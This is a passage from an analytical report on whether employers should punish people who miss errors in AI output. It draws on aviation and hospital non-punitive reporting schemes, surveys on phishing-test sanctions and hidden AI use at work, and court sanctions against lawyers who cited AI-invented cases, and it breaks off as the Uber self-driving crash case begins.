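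The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes a system in which anyone, including pilots, flight attendants, mechanics, dispatchers and drone operators, can report a hazard or a mistake to NASA. NASA stamps the part of the form that identifies the reporter, sends it back as a receipt and keeps no copy. It then removes other identifying details from the report. The FAA won't use the reports to punish people unless they concern crimes or accidents. NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

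The FAA may still hear about a violation from someone else. It can then make a formal finding against the pilot, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the licence if the pilot meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of the rules during the previous five years.
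- The pilot reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Air traffic controllers have a separate programme. The waiver also covers only the FAA's penalties, so an airline could still discipline its own pilot. British regulators went further on this point. In a policy that Marx quotes, they said they expected airlines not to punish staff for reported inadvertent lapses, unless safety required action or the person had been grossly negligent. But the British promise not to prosecute covered only breaches that the regulator learned of through a report, while the American waiver gives a pilot a reason to report even when a controller has already seen the mistake on radar.

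### Denmark's reporting law

In 1997, Denmark's freedom of information law forced the country's aviation regulator to reveal the contents of its incident reports. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by an official at the regulator. So people may stop reporting when they fear publicity, even if penalties haven't increased.

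In 2001 the Danish parliament passed a law that made incident reporting in aviation compulsory, confidential and non-punitive. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) sets out the terms. Pilots, controllers and others who report an incident within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline, unless the incident involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. People can be fined for failing to report an incident or for revealing a reporter's identity. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller is immune only if they report it too. Danish controllers therefore had to weigh the chance that someone else would report them. That chance is usually much smaller for a reviewer who checks AI outputs alone.

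The size of the effect depends on which reports one counts. GAIN states that air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 in the year before. But the new system also covered small deviations and technical faults that controllers had rarely reported. Reports of aircraft getting too close to each other, a fairer comparison, rose from 15 to between 40 and 50. Among flight crews the increase was a little over 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The increase seems to have lasted, since the regulator received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and was still averaging about 3,700 a year in early 2007.

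It is unclear how much of this came from removing punishment, because the law also introduced strict confidentiality and fines for failing to report. Denmark's air traffic control company, Naviair, also briefed its controllers at length, set up a new department with six investigators, and told each reporter what the investigation had found. An employer that only announced an end to punishment for mistakes would be copying one part of the system.

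### Why better-led units reported more errors

In the 1990s the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson found more recorded drug errors in hospital units with better leadership and teamwork, the opposite of what she had expected. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper, describes the study. For six months, investigators looked for errors in eight units at two hospitals by reading patients' charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports from staff. They recorded between 2.3 and 23.7 errors per 1,000 patient days. A survey asked 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units. Units that rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly tended to have more recorded errors, with a correlation of 0.74.

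Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report their errors. Her best evidence comes from splitting the errors by how the investigators learned of them. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31, which was not statistically significant, for errors that also showed up in the charts. Another researcher, who hadn't seen the error counts or the survey, observed the units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes. The ranking closely matched the error counts, apart from one unit. In the least open unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager made her feel "on trial".

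Eight units is a small sample, and the survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a weaker, statistically non-significant correlation with errors. Edmondson also acknowledged that she couldn't separate the errors people made from those investigators detected, so her results don't show that the open units were safer.

Raw counts of reported errors mislead when units report different shares of their errors. A unit that makes 20 errors and reports a fifth of them records 4. A unit that makes 10 and reports four fifths records 8, so the safer unit appears to make twice as many errors. An employer that rewards managers for low error counts would reward the manager of the less safe unit and give the better manager a reason to discourage reports.

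To interpret a rising count of reported mistakes, an employer needs a measure of mistakes that doesn't depend on anyone's honesty. Edmondson had the charts for this, and an employer of AI reviewers can use planted errors. If voluntary reports of misses rise from 10 to 20 a month while reviewers still miss 40% of planted errors, and neither the workload nor the AI has changed, reviewers are probably noticing or admitting more of their misses. If the share of planted errors they miss has instead risen from 40% to 60%, the extra misses could account for about half the increase in reports.

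### Workplaces that punish reports

Lucian Leape, a Harvard professor whose testimony to Congress Marx quotes, estimated that hospital reporting systems picked up only 2% to 3% of major errors, and he blamed punishment for this. Marx also reproduces a large US airline's disciplinary policy, which might have led staff to keep quiet. An employee who made an error of judgement and reported the mishap within ten minutes received a disciplinary letter and five days off without pay. Hiding it could mean dismissal, so employees had a reason to report a first mishap. But a second within eighteen months meant dismissal even if the employee reported it, while an employee who hid it would lose their job only if the airline found out.

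Leape's estimate and the airline's policy suggest why people might stay silent, but neither shows how many kept quiet out of fear of punishment. Hospital staff may also fail to report an error because they never noticed it.

### Restorative programmes

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues that just culture, as Reason and Marx describe it, is still mainly about how much blame a person deserves. He calls this approach retributive. A restorative approach starts by asking who has been hurt, what they need and who should provide it. The people involved in an incident, including patients and families, answer these questions together. Staff remain accountable by explaining what happened and helping to repair the harm.

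Mersey Care, an NHS trust in the Liverpool area with about 8,000 staff, adopted this approach in 2016. It replaced many investigations with conversations among those involved, stopped suspending staff unless there was evidence of a threat, removed judgemental language from its policies and offered more support after incidents. *Restorative Just Culture* (Kaur, de Boer and colleagues, 2019) compared the trust's records before and after. Disciplinary and suspension cases in two divisions fell from 66 to 37. Requests for counselling rose from an average of 283 a year to 378, and staff turnover fell.

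The drop in cases shows that managers carried out the policy by choosing to suspend fewer people, but it doesn't show that staff behaved differently. Reports of adverse events are more relevant, and they rose by 7% to 18% a year from 2014 to 2017. But that period begins two years before the programme, so reports may already have been rising. Kaur and colleagues also assumed that the true number of incidents stayed the same, which a count of reports can't establish.

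They also estimated that the programme saved about £2.5 million a year, by attributing half of the fall in costs to it without any evidence for that share. After adjustment for inflation and acquisitions, salary costs fell from £157 million to £143 million in the first year but rose to £154 million in the second. The evaluation had no comparison trust, and its interviewees were mostly managers. Dekker and two of the trust's executives were among its authors.

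Northumbria University's *Restorative Just Culture CPD course launch* gives later figures that show larger falls, with disciplinary investigations down 85% and suspensions down 95% even though the workforce had more than doubled. That page advertises a course the university runs with the trust. The Mersey Care results reasonably suggest that a large employer can discipline far fewer people without obvious disaster, but they are little evidence of whether patients were safer.

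### Do more reports lead to fewer accidents?

No controlled trial seems to have tested this. Denmark again has the most useful record. Early reports under the new law included many cases where an aircraft might have ended up on a runway without permission. In autumn 2002 the regulator ran a campaign about the problem for flying clubs, training schools and others. Christensen gives the number of these runway incursions in Danish private aviation:

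| 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 52 | 31 | 18 | 9 |

The jump in 2003 may mean that the campaign got more people to report. The later fall is less likely to reflect a drop in reporting, because reporting remained compulsory and the total number of reports across Danish aviation held up. The reports plausibly revealed a problem that the regulator then helped to fix. But the figures have no comparison group, and most of the problem was at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. A change in traffic there could have produced much of the fall, and some decline was likely anyway after such a bad year.

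*Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk Safety Talk*, in Infection Control Today, describes a survey of 54 Belgian hospital nursing teams. The survey asked whether head nurses acted on what they said about safety and whether nurses would report a treatment error, and six months later the researchers looked at the teams' errors. Following teams over time is better than comparing them on a single day, but head nurses weren't randomly assigned, so teams with good head nurses may have differed in other ways.

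Reports can prevent accidents only if somebody acts on them. Acting on them could be particularly effective with AI, because thousands of reviewers may be checking output from the same model. If one doctor reports that the AI left out an allergy when the record listed it under an old brand name, the hospital can look for the same omission in every other draft, whereas punishing the doctor would correct one person at most.

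### Disputes over the line

Someone still has to decide which acts deserve punishment. EATM's *Just Culture Guidance Material for Interfacing with the Judicial* (2022), written for European air traffic management, warns that drawing a line between punishable and unpunished acts defines a just culture but can also undermine it. Reviewers have a reason not to report a miss if they can't predict how a manager will classify it, and that manager may have set the quota. The patient-safety organisation ECRI has found that hospital leaders can often define the three categories correctly while their personnel procedures still treat staff unjustly.

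Dekker's *Retributive and Restorative Just Cultures* presents a problem with abolishing the line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. If everything is acceptable, staff may see no reason to act carefully or to report. It may be better to change who decides what is acceptable. GAIN suggests a team drawn from safety, operations, management and personnel. Naviair's investigators generally keep working as controllers, which gives them credibility with the people they interview. An employer of AI reviewers could likewise include working reviewers on the panel and leave out whoever set the quota.

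Hindsight distorts the judgement, whoever makes it. Once people know that a summary gave the wrong policy limit, the error looks obvious. They also blame someone more when the harm is worse. Aviation investigators can't replay a near-collision for controllers who don't know how it ended, but an employer can easily give a document to reviewers who don't know it contains an error. The employer can add the same summary to twenty colleagues' queues without comment, have them work at the usual speed, and count how many approve it. If eight do, the panel will find it hard to argue that only a careless reviewer could have missed the error.

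The American and Danish aviation schemes both withdraw protection if there was an accident, so the same lapse can bring immunity or prosecution depending on luck. This does give people a reason to report early, before anyone is hurt. If a doctor has approved a wrong letter, reporting it an hour sooner may prevent harm to the patient.

Critics also worry that immunity shelters careless people. The schemes limit this risk by excluding recklessness, and the FAA's waiver isn't available to someone with a recent violation. Danish investigators can tell management about a controller whose competence has declined, and the employer can retrain or even decertify that person as long as the purpose isn't punishment. Marx recommends something similar for people who make repeated errors, after checking whether the task is causing the errors. However, a reviewer who loses their job may not care whether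 the employer meant it as punishment, and a promise of immunity is worth less if reports often lead to reassignment. None of these records shows whether people took less care once they had immunity, because none includes a comparable group without it.

People harmed by a mistake may want more than an assurance that the organisation has learned from it. Marx replies that compensation and punishment are separate matters. In New Zealand, for example, a public scheme compensates injured patients, while the criminal courts deal with reckless practitioners. But victims may also want an explanation or an apology, and confidential reporting can keep the facts from them. *Humanising processes after harm part 2* adds other needs, including a fair process and respectful treatment. *Humanizing harm* argues that restorative meetings can meet these needs because the people responsible take part and can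 apologise in person, though it calls the evidence that patients benefit tentative. Some families will still want someone punished, which a restorative process can't promise.

### Volunteered mistakes and exposed ones

All these schemes reward people for telling the organisation something it might not have found out. When a reviewer misses a planted error, the employer knows before the reviewer does, so the reviewer has nothing to disclose. The usual reason for granting immunity, that it encourages people to share information, doesn't apply, so the success of confidential reporting in aviation is weak evidence for not punishing people who fail planted tests.

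The distinction between human error, shortcuts and recklessness still applies when reviewers miss planted errors, and it is easier to draw there. These misses harm no one, so severity can't bias the employer's judgment, and the employer can compare many reviewers on the same item. Punishing reviewers for failed tests could still lead them to report fewer real misses, if it makes them doubt a promise of immunity.

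An employer could also use reliance drills to measure how often reviewers disclose their own mistakes. At present a drill ends with an immediate warning. The employer could sometimes hold back the approved output and wait a day before revealing the test, which would give the reviewer time to return to the draft and report the miss, much as a pilot has ten days to write to NASA. Few reviewers would do so, since most wouldn't know they had missed anything. But if the employer ran the same delayed tests in departments with different disciplinary rules, it could compare how often people came forward after similar mistakes. None of the aviation or hospital records allow that comparison.

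## Surveys of punishment, fear and hidden AI use

The best-known promises not to punish honest mistakes are in aviation and health care. Surveys give some idea of how often other employers punish people and how staff respond. Most are about phishing or AI use in general, and none seems to include responses from people who check AI outputs about what happens after they miss an error.

### How common sanctions are

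Blythe, Gray and Collins (2020), in *Human cyber risk management by awareness professionals*, surveyed the people who run security-awareness programmes and found sanctions in 90% of their organisations. CREST lists the sanctions and the most popular rewards:

| Sanction | Share of organisations | Reward | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the line manager | 63% | Certificate | 63% |
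| Repeating an online course | 51% | Public recognition | 63% |
| Meeting with a security professional | 49% | Gift | 49% |
| Disciplinary action | 42% | | |
| Reduced access to systems | 32% | | |
| Computer locked until training is complete | 17% | | |
| Naming and shaming | 15% | | |

These figures cover security behaviour in general, so they overstate how often employers discipline people just for failing a phishing test. Organisations tended to escalate after failed tests, with more training or sanctions for people who kept clicking. The 90% also includes employers whose harshest sanction is making people repeat a course.

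The training company CybSafe (2019) publicly invited security professionals to answer the survey, so the respondents were probably more interested in phishing than most of their peers. CREST's summary does not include the number of respondents. Blythe and colleagues found no factors that predicted the use of sanctions, though they tested several, including how much control the professionals had over rewards and how inclined they were to blame users. Perhaps the people who run the tests have little say in the penalties. But nine out of ten organisations used sanctions, which left few without them for comparison.

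Estimates for phishing alone are lower. Proofpoint's *Most Orgs Don’t Know If Phishing Consequence Models Are Working* describes an older survey by the security company, in which 42% of respondents enforced consequences for people who repeatedly fell for phishing. In *What Makes Phishing Simulation Campaigns (Un)Acceptable?*, Schwab, Nussbaum and colleagues surveyed employees instead. Of 179 people in the UK who had experienced simulated phishing at work, 44% said that falling for it had consequences, and most of those who gave details mentioned training.

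Some employers go as far as dismissing people. For Arctic Wolf's *Human Risk Behavior Snapshot* (2025), a research firm surveyed 855 senior IT and security leaders in 17 countries. Of these, 77% said they had dismissed an employee for falling for a scam such as phishing or would do so, up from 66% a year earlier. The 77% combines real and hypothetical dismissals, and the mix of countries had changed slightly since the previous survey.

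Arctic Wolf, which sells security training, recommends educating employees instead of dismissing them. It reports that 88% of the leaders who had tried "remediation" thought it worked. But these leaders were judging their own decisions, and Arctic Wolf counts restricting an employee's access as remediation, which the employee may well see as a penalty.

The same firm surveyed 855 other staff, 97% of whom said they felt comfortable reporting security incidents. All were middle or senior managers, who may have less to fear than junior staff. Yet about half had clicked on a link they thought could be phishing, and the breakdown of their answers implies that roughly three in ten of those hadn't reported it. Among the IT leaders, 65% had clicked, and about a quarter of those hadn't reported it. Arctic Wolf suggests embarrassment or fear of dismissal as possible reasons, but its figures don't show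 why people stayed silent.

### What employees think of tests and penalties

Schwab and colleagues also ran an experiment on which penalties people find acceptable. They asked 793 UK residents, including the 179 above, to imagine reviewing their employer's plan for a simulated phishing campaign and to rate it from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 10 (fully acceptable). The plans varied at random in whether employees had consented beforehand, whether the fake email promised a pay rise, and what happened to people who clicked.

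A plan with no consent, no fake promise of a pay rise and no consequences scored about 6.5. Consent raised the score by 0.9 points, and the fake promise lowered it by 0.5. Making people who clicked attend an interview lowered it by 1.6 points and dismissing them lowered it by 3.4, while sending them on training made no detectable difference. Consent offset only about a quarter of the drop from dismissal. Individual ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, so people disagreed much more than the averages suggest.

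The result for training differs from CREST's laboratory experiment, where people who had to take a course thought it unfair. People may find retraining more reasonable as a policy than when it interrupts their own work.

Some security researchers had suggested that resentful employees might click on simulated phishing links as a protest. Schwab and colleagues found little sign of this. People rated their likelihood of clicking on a link they knew was their employer's test at an average of 2.1 out of 10, and the threatened consequences made no detectable difference. But nobody in the experiment risked losing a real job, and it didn't measure vigilance or willingness to report a mistake.

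Failing a real phishing test may upset people less than critics of these tests fear. In *Simulated Stress*, Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2024) surveyed employees of a large manufacturer immediately after they clicked on a simulated phishing email or reported one. The 309 who clicked rated their current stress at 5.4 out of 10, compared with 3.4 among the 99 who reported it.

Failure seems to explain little of this gap in stress. The people who had clicked rated their stress on an average working day at 5.5, so they were about as stressed as usual. Most of the gap came from the people who had reported the email, who were well below their usual 4.8. Those who had clicked did say they felt slightly more stressed than before, so the test may have had a small effect.

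They were also less confident about recognising phishing, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 4.1. Some said that clicking had shaken their confidence, which may be a reasonable reaction, but less confident people may also be more likely to click. Of those who had clicked and left comments, 82% considered the campaign effective. A few reacted badly, including one who wrote of feeling "worthless within the company". Only 5.4% of the employees who had clicked or reported answered the questionnaire, and the angriest may have closed it or suspected it was another test.

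Chen, Doublet and colleagues (2024), in *What Motivates and Discourages Employees in Phishing Interventions*, held focus groups with 34 employees of a European university that sent everyone a simulated phishing email each month. People who clicked saw advice and later received a link to online courses. Participants gave reasons for disengaging that were mostly unrelated to punishment, such as being short of time or finding the courses dull or too easy. Some assumed that every phishing email was a test and saw no point in reporting it, and others had stopped reporting because nobody told them whether their reports helped.

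Some employees described milder fears. One was wary of the courses because a previous employer had tracked the results and made people with low marks retake them. Another worried that the IT staff would think she was stupid if she reported the wrong email. People can still be afraid of looking foolish when their employer promises not to discipline anyone. But some employees wanted a compulsory course for people who clicked repeatedly, and one group suggested punishing them with extra tests.

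Focus groups can't show how common each of these reasons is, but the complaint about getting no reply seems relevant to AI review. A doctor who reports a wrong draft and never hears what happened may not report the next one, even at a hospital that punishes nobody. A short reply explaining what the hospital did about the draft would take very little effort.

### Hidden AI use and unchecked outputs

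Surveys about AI at work mostly cover people who use it for their own tasks. These people decide whether to accept an AI's output, so they are reviewers in a sense, even if nobody has given them that job.

One of the largest is the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), which covered 32,352 employees in 47 countries. The employees who used AI at work gave these answers:

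| Behaviour | Ever | Rarely | At least sometimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on AI output without evaluating it | 66% | 24% | 42% |
| Put in less effort because they could rely on AI | 72% | 21% | 51% |
| Made mistakes in their work because of AI | 56% | 25% | 31% |

The first column is the most striking, but it includes people who had done these things only once or twice. The figure for mistakes undercounts them, because it covers only the ones people noticed. Someone who never checks an output could honestly answer that AI has never led them into an error. The survey dates from 2024, and both the models and people's habits have changed since.

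In the survey, employees under more strain at work tended to use AI more complacently, with a correlation of 0.31. Overworked people may skip checks to save time, which would fit the earlier evidence about time limits, but other explanations are possible.

Concealment was also common, with 57% saying they had used AI in ways that weren't transparent, such as presenting its work as their own or avoiding disclosure. The University of Melbourne and KPMG recommend a workplace where people feel safe to be open about AI, but they report no link between concealment and fear of punishment in their findings on misuse.

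Strict rules also don't seem to prevent misuse. Behaviour such as uploading company information to public AI tools was most common among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI (67%), followed by those with a policy guiding its use (56%) and those with no policy (33%). Bans may not be the cause, since an employer may ban AI because staff have already misused it, and employees can't break a policy where none exists.

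Smaller surveys do cover why people hide their AI use, and the answers are mixed. Fortune (2025) reports that in a survey of over 1,000 US workers by the software company WalkMe, 48.8% hid their use to avoid judgement. Among top executives, the share was 53.4%. Executives are the least likely to face discipline for using AI, so this looks more like embarrassment than fear of a penalty.

Some people hide their AI use for reasons other than guilt. In a survey by the software company Ivanti, covered in EMARKETER's *AI at work*, 32% kept their AI use from their employer, and 36% of those said they liked having a secret advantage. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* describes another survey in which many older workers who hadn't disclosed their use saw no need to.

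A survey of US workers by the marketing agency OutreachX offers the closest link to punishment. According to BetaNews' *Shadow AI?*, 45% had used AI without telling a manager, and 30% hid their use because they feared they could lose their job. They may have feared being dismissed for using AI or being replaced by it. Caldwell (2026), in *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI*, cites a survey that suggests the second fear. Among US employees anxious about layoffs, 62.8% had never told their manager that AI was doing the work, and the figure was 74.3% at companies that had already made layoffs. A promise not to discipline anyone would do little to reassure workers who expect to be made redundant if they admit that AI does their work.

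None of these surveys establishes that fear of punishment makes people conceal their AI use. Most come from companies with a commercial interest, and they word their questions differently, so the gap between 32% and 48.8% is weak evidence of how concealment varies or whether it is rising.

The fear of judgement appears realistic. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* describes an experiment in which nearly 1,000 US office workers rated a hypothetical colleague. When the colleague disclosed using AI, participants rated them as much lazier and were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend them for a prominent project, even though the work was identical. The impression of laziness almost disappeared among participants at companies that celebrate AI use. That comparison wasn't randomized, though, and people who like AI may choose to work at such companies.

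Fortune (2026) reports that 78% of executives wanted to discipline people for using unapproved AI tools, but only 21% of workers had ever received a warning about AI policy and 34% didn't know which tools their employer had approved. Under the just-culture tests described earlier, a manager would first have to ask whether the rule was available and intelligible, and for many of these workers it wasn't.

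Hiding the use of AI is different from hiding a missed error. A doctor whose hospital supplies AI drafts has no AI use to hide, but could still hide an error they missed. The two are connected when someone secretly uses AI to write a report, because colleagues won't know to check for errors typical of AI. If the author later finds an invented figure in the report, they can't explain how it got there without admitting they used AI.

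### How hospital staff rate the response to errors

Hospital surveys cover what happens after a mistake more directly. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) collects results from a standard questionnaire on safety culture. Its 2024 figures, summarised in AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*, cover 284,036 staff at 445 hospitals. More than 80% were positive about teamwork, but only 64% were positive about the response to errors, which includes whether leaders treat staff fairly after mistakes, learn from what happened and support the people involved.

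Response to errors also scored 64% in AHRQ slides from before the 2024 report, below the average of 71% across all topics. Some of the other 36% gave neutral answers and others may have been unhappy with the learning or the support, so not all of them described a punitive workplace. Hospitals also choose whether to submit their results, according to HASC's *Share Your SOPS Hospital Survey Results* (2026). Those that take safety seriously may be more likely to do so.

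Combining such scores with reporting rates, as Edmondson did for eight hospital units, would not prove that a harsh climate stops people from reporting, because understaffing could produce the same pattern. Only 55% of the hospital staff said they had enough colleagues to handle the workload. Overwork may make managers short-tempered and leave nurses no time to fill in a report form.

A survey could find that staff hide more of their mistakes under harsh managers even if harshness had no effect. Suppose that staff hide 50% of their mistakes in overstretched units and 20% in well-staffed ones, however their manager treats them. If 80% of harsh units and 20% of lenient ones are overstretched, and all units make the same number of mistakes, staff will hide 44% of their mistakes in the harsh units and 26% in the lenient ones. Hiding mistakes could also lead to harshness, if managers become harsher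 after discovering that staff have hidden something.

An employer could learn more by relaxing its penalties in some randomly chosen departments first and surveying staff in every department before and after. People who hide mistakes from their manager may also hide them when answering their employer's survey. Having an outside organisation run the survey would help, but staff who distrust their employer may still doubt that their answers are anonymous.

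## Cases of people held responsible for AI errors

Lawyers, a test driver and software engineers have been held responsible for mistakes that an automated system made and they failed to catch. Their cases show how punitive and blame-free regimes operate, including who takes the blame and how people behave once someone has found the error. The cases can't show a regime's average effect, because nobody writes up the errors that reviewers caught, and no case includes a similar person whom the court or employer treated differently.

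### Court sanctions for invented citations

A lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for its contents, so a lawyer who drafts with AI is responsible for checking the draft. AI models sometimes invent court cases, and since 2023 judges have punished lawyers for citing them. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions from around the world in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

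Many cases end with a warning. At the other extreme, a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs in March 2026, possibly a record, according to Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs, which an expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. Georgia's Supreme Court barred a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months.

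Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took these US figures from Charlotin's database:

| | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | 524 | 668 |
| Cases where a lawyer was responsible | 208 | 256 |
| Monetary sanctions | 97 | 58 |
| Sanctions of $1,000 to $5,000 | 37 | 26 |
| Sanctions above $50,000 | 4 | 2 |
| Referrals for professional discipline | 59 | 21 |

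The share of recorded cases that led to a monetary sanction fell from 19% to 9%, and the share that led to a referral fell from 11% to 3%, although Langham describes a continuing crackdown. Lawyers made up about the same proportion of the cases in both years, so a change in who was responsible doesn't explain the drop. Part of the drop is probably temporary, because courts usually ask for an explanation before they impose a fine, and many of the 2026 cases were still open in July. Still, headlines about record penalties are a poor guide to what a typical lawyer should expect.

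### Whether sanctions slowed the problem

In July 2025, Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, publicly reprimanded three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn*, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. The lawyers had confirmed that ChatGPT made up citations in their side's filings. Manasco decided that small fines weren't working, reasoning that there would be fewer such cases if fines and embarrassment deterred lawyers, according to Daily Journal's *Alabama case shows how AI shortcuts can be a fast track*. *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes other courts imposing harsher sanctions for the same reason, and calls sanctions reactive and unevenly applied.

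But a rising count doesn't show that sanctions failed. The number of recorded cases depends on how many filings people write with AI, how often the AI invents something, how often the person fails to catch it, and how often a court notices and mentions it in a decision. Suppose the number of AI-drafted filings triples, fear of sanctions leads lawyers to halve the share that cite an invented case, and courts become twice as likely to notice. Recorded cases would triple even though the sanctions had worked well.

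AI use and the detection of AI errors have both grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Free tools can now check citations against court records, and commercial services can check whole briefs.

The count has since been falling, from 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 recorded in the fourth by late November. Charlotin, who recorded the cases, attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, not sanctions. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before, or even less carefully.

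Some of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin finds more cases. At the end of December 2025, his database held about 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the four quarterly figures for 2026 from the latest total leaves 944 for 2025 and earlier. He therefore seems to have added over 200 older cases since then, increasing the count for that period by about a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by 25%, it will pass the current figure for the first quarter.

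The figures for lawyers, whom professional sanctions should deter most, look less encouraging. *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), compiled from the same database by the software company Vaquill, shows 207 US decisions involving a lawyer in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by 10 October.

The type of error is changing too. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, reports that in 933 of the 2,203 matters then in the database, someone had cited a real authority for something it didn't support. A tool that only checks whether a case exists will miss these errors, and so will a busy judge. A fall in invented cases could therefore accompany a rise in errors that nobody records. Demir also cites research showing that invented citations did not consistently become rarer across eight generations of ChatGPT models, so improvement in AI is a less certain explanation than Charlotin suggests.

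A better test would check every citation in a random sample of filings, including filings nobody has complained about. Researchers could compare courts that fine heavily with courts that mostly warn, before and after their policies diverged. No such comparison seems to exist. The recorded cases also aren't a representative sample. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, analysed 114 US cases involving lawyers and found that about 90% came from solo practices or small firms. Large firms may check more carefully or be better at fixing errors before a judge sees them.

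### Lawyers who admitted the error

Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent US cases of AI errors by lawyers. Lawyers who promptly admitted the error faced serious consequences much less often than those who gave misleading explanations or shifted the blame. But nearly every error that mattered a lot to the case brought a serious consequence, whatever the lawyer did next.

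*Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a federal appeals court opinion by Chief Judge Elrod (2026), describes a reply brief with 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements. When the court asked the lawyer, Heather Hersh, to explain, she said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. She didn't admit using AI until the court asked her directly, and then said it had only helped to organise her arguments. The court didn't believe her and fined her $2,500, adding that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming.

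Another judge had earlier been gentler with Hersh in a different case. In June 2025 that judge found that she had acted recklessly, but imposed no fine and trusted that she had learned to be diligent and candid. Her firm had promised to reinforce its standards. The warning didn't prevent another failure, though this doesn't show that a fine would have done better.

In *Dec v. Mullin*, a different appeals court found that an immigration lawyer's brief cited two cases and a quotation that did not exist. The lawyer denied using AI and said she had probably copied the passage from an old brief she could no longer find. She also apologised, took responsibility for the error and explained that her firm's caseload had grown sharply. The court found her denial plausible, partly because the errors were few and supported an undisputed point. It publicly admonished her but imposed no other penalty,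 which rewarded her for taking responsibility rather than for revealing anything.

Lawyers who misled the court have often received harsher penalties. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI "Hallucinated Cases" Lead to $47K Sanctions* (2026) reports that Manasco found another lawyer had repeatedly and intentionally misled her about his use of AI, and that the case ended in sanctions of $47,000. Nebraska's highest court referred a lawyer for discipline after he denied using AI and blamed a broken computer.

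Admitting the error doesn't guarantee leniency, though. The three lawyers in *Johnson v. Dunn* admitted theirs and were still removed from the case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that another lawyer admitted to using ChatGPT when the court asked, and the court fined her and referred her for discipline. Bobb (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, describes a publicly funded defence lawyer who showed remorse but still lost his fees and was removed from the case. The false quotations had delayed an indigent client's criminal appeal, and the court cared more about that than about the lawyer's intentions.

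These comparisons may exaggerate the benefit of candour. Lawyers with the worst errors have the most reason to lie, and those who take responsibility are sometimes less at fault. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each and spared a third who had accepted responsibility. But the third lawyer had only received the brief at the last minute.

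In nearly all of these cases, the lawyer admitted the error after someone else had found it, unlike pilots who report unnoticed mistakes to NASA. A speaker at a legal technology conference, quoted in ABA Journal, told lawyers to write to the court immediately. But a lawyer who quietly corrects a brief in time may never appear in a written decision, so the database can't show how often lawyers volunteer their mistakes or how courts treat them when they do.

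Leniency toward people who confess after being caught could discourage early disclosure. Suppose a lawyer who reports an invented citation unprompted pays $1,000, one who admits it when caught pays $2,000, and one who denies it pays $5,000. A lawyer who cares only about money and would otherwise deny everything does better to report if the chance of discovery is above 20%. One who would otherwise confess when caught does better to report only if the chance is above 50%. Courts that want early reports therefore need a large gap between the first two penalties, not just between the last two. An employer who promises to be understanding with reviewers who confess once a manager has found the miss could discourage early reports in the same way.

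Some critics think the penalties are too harsh. Artigliere and Hamilton (2025), in *Reasonable or Overreach?*, ask courts to separate honest mistakes from recklessness, as a just culture does, and question severe sanctions when the actual harm is usually small. However, the opposing side and the court have to spend time tracking down each invented case, and citing a case without reading it is also a choice.

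### The safety driver in the Uber crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car. Her job was to watch the road and the car's behaviour and take over if it made a mistake. Uber also expected its safety drivers to monitor messages on a screen in the centre console and flag events for engineers to examine.

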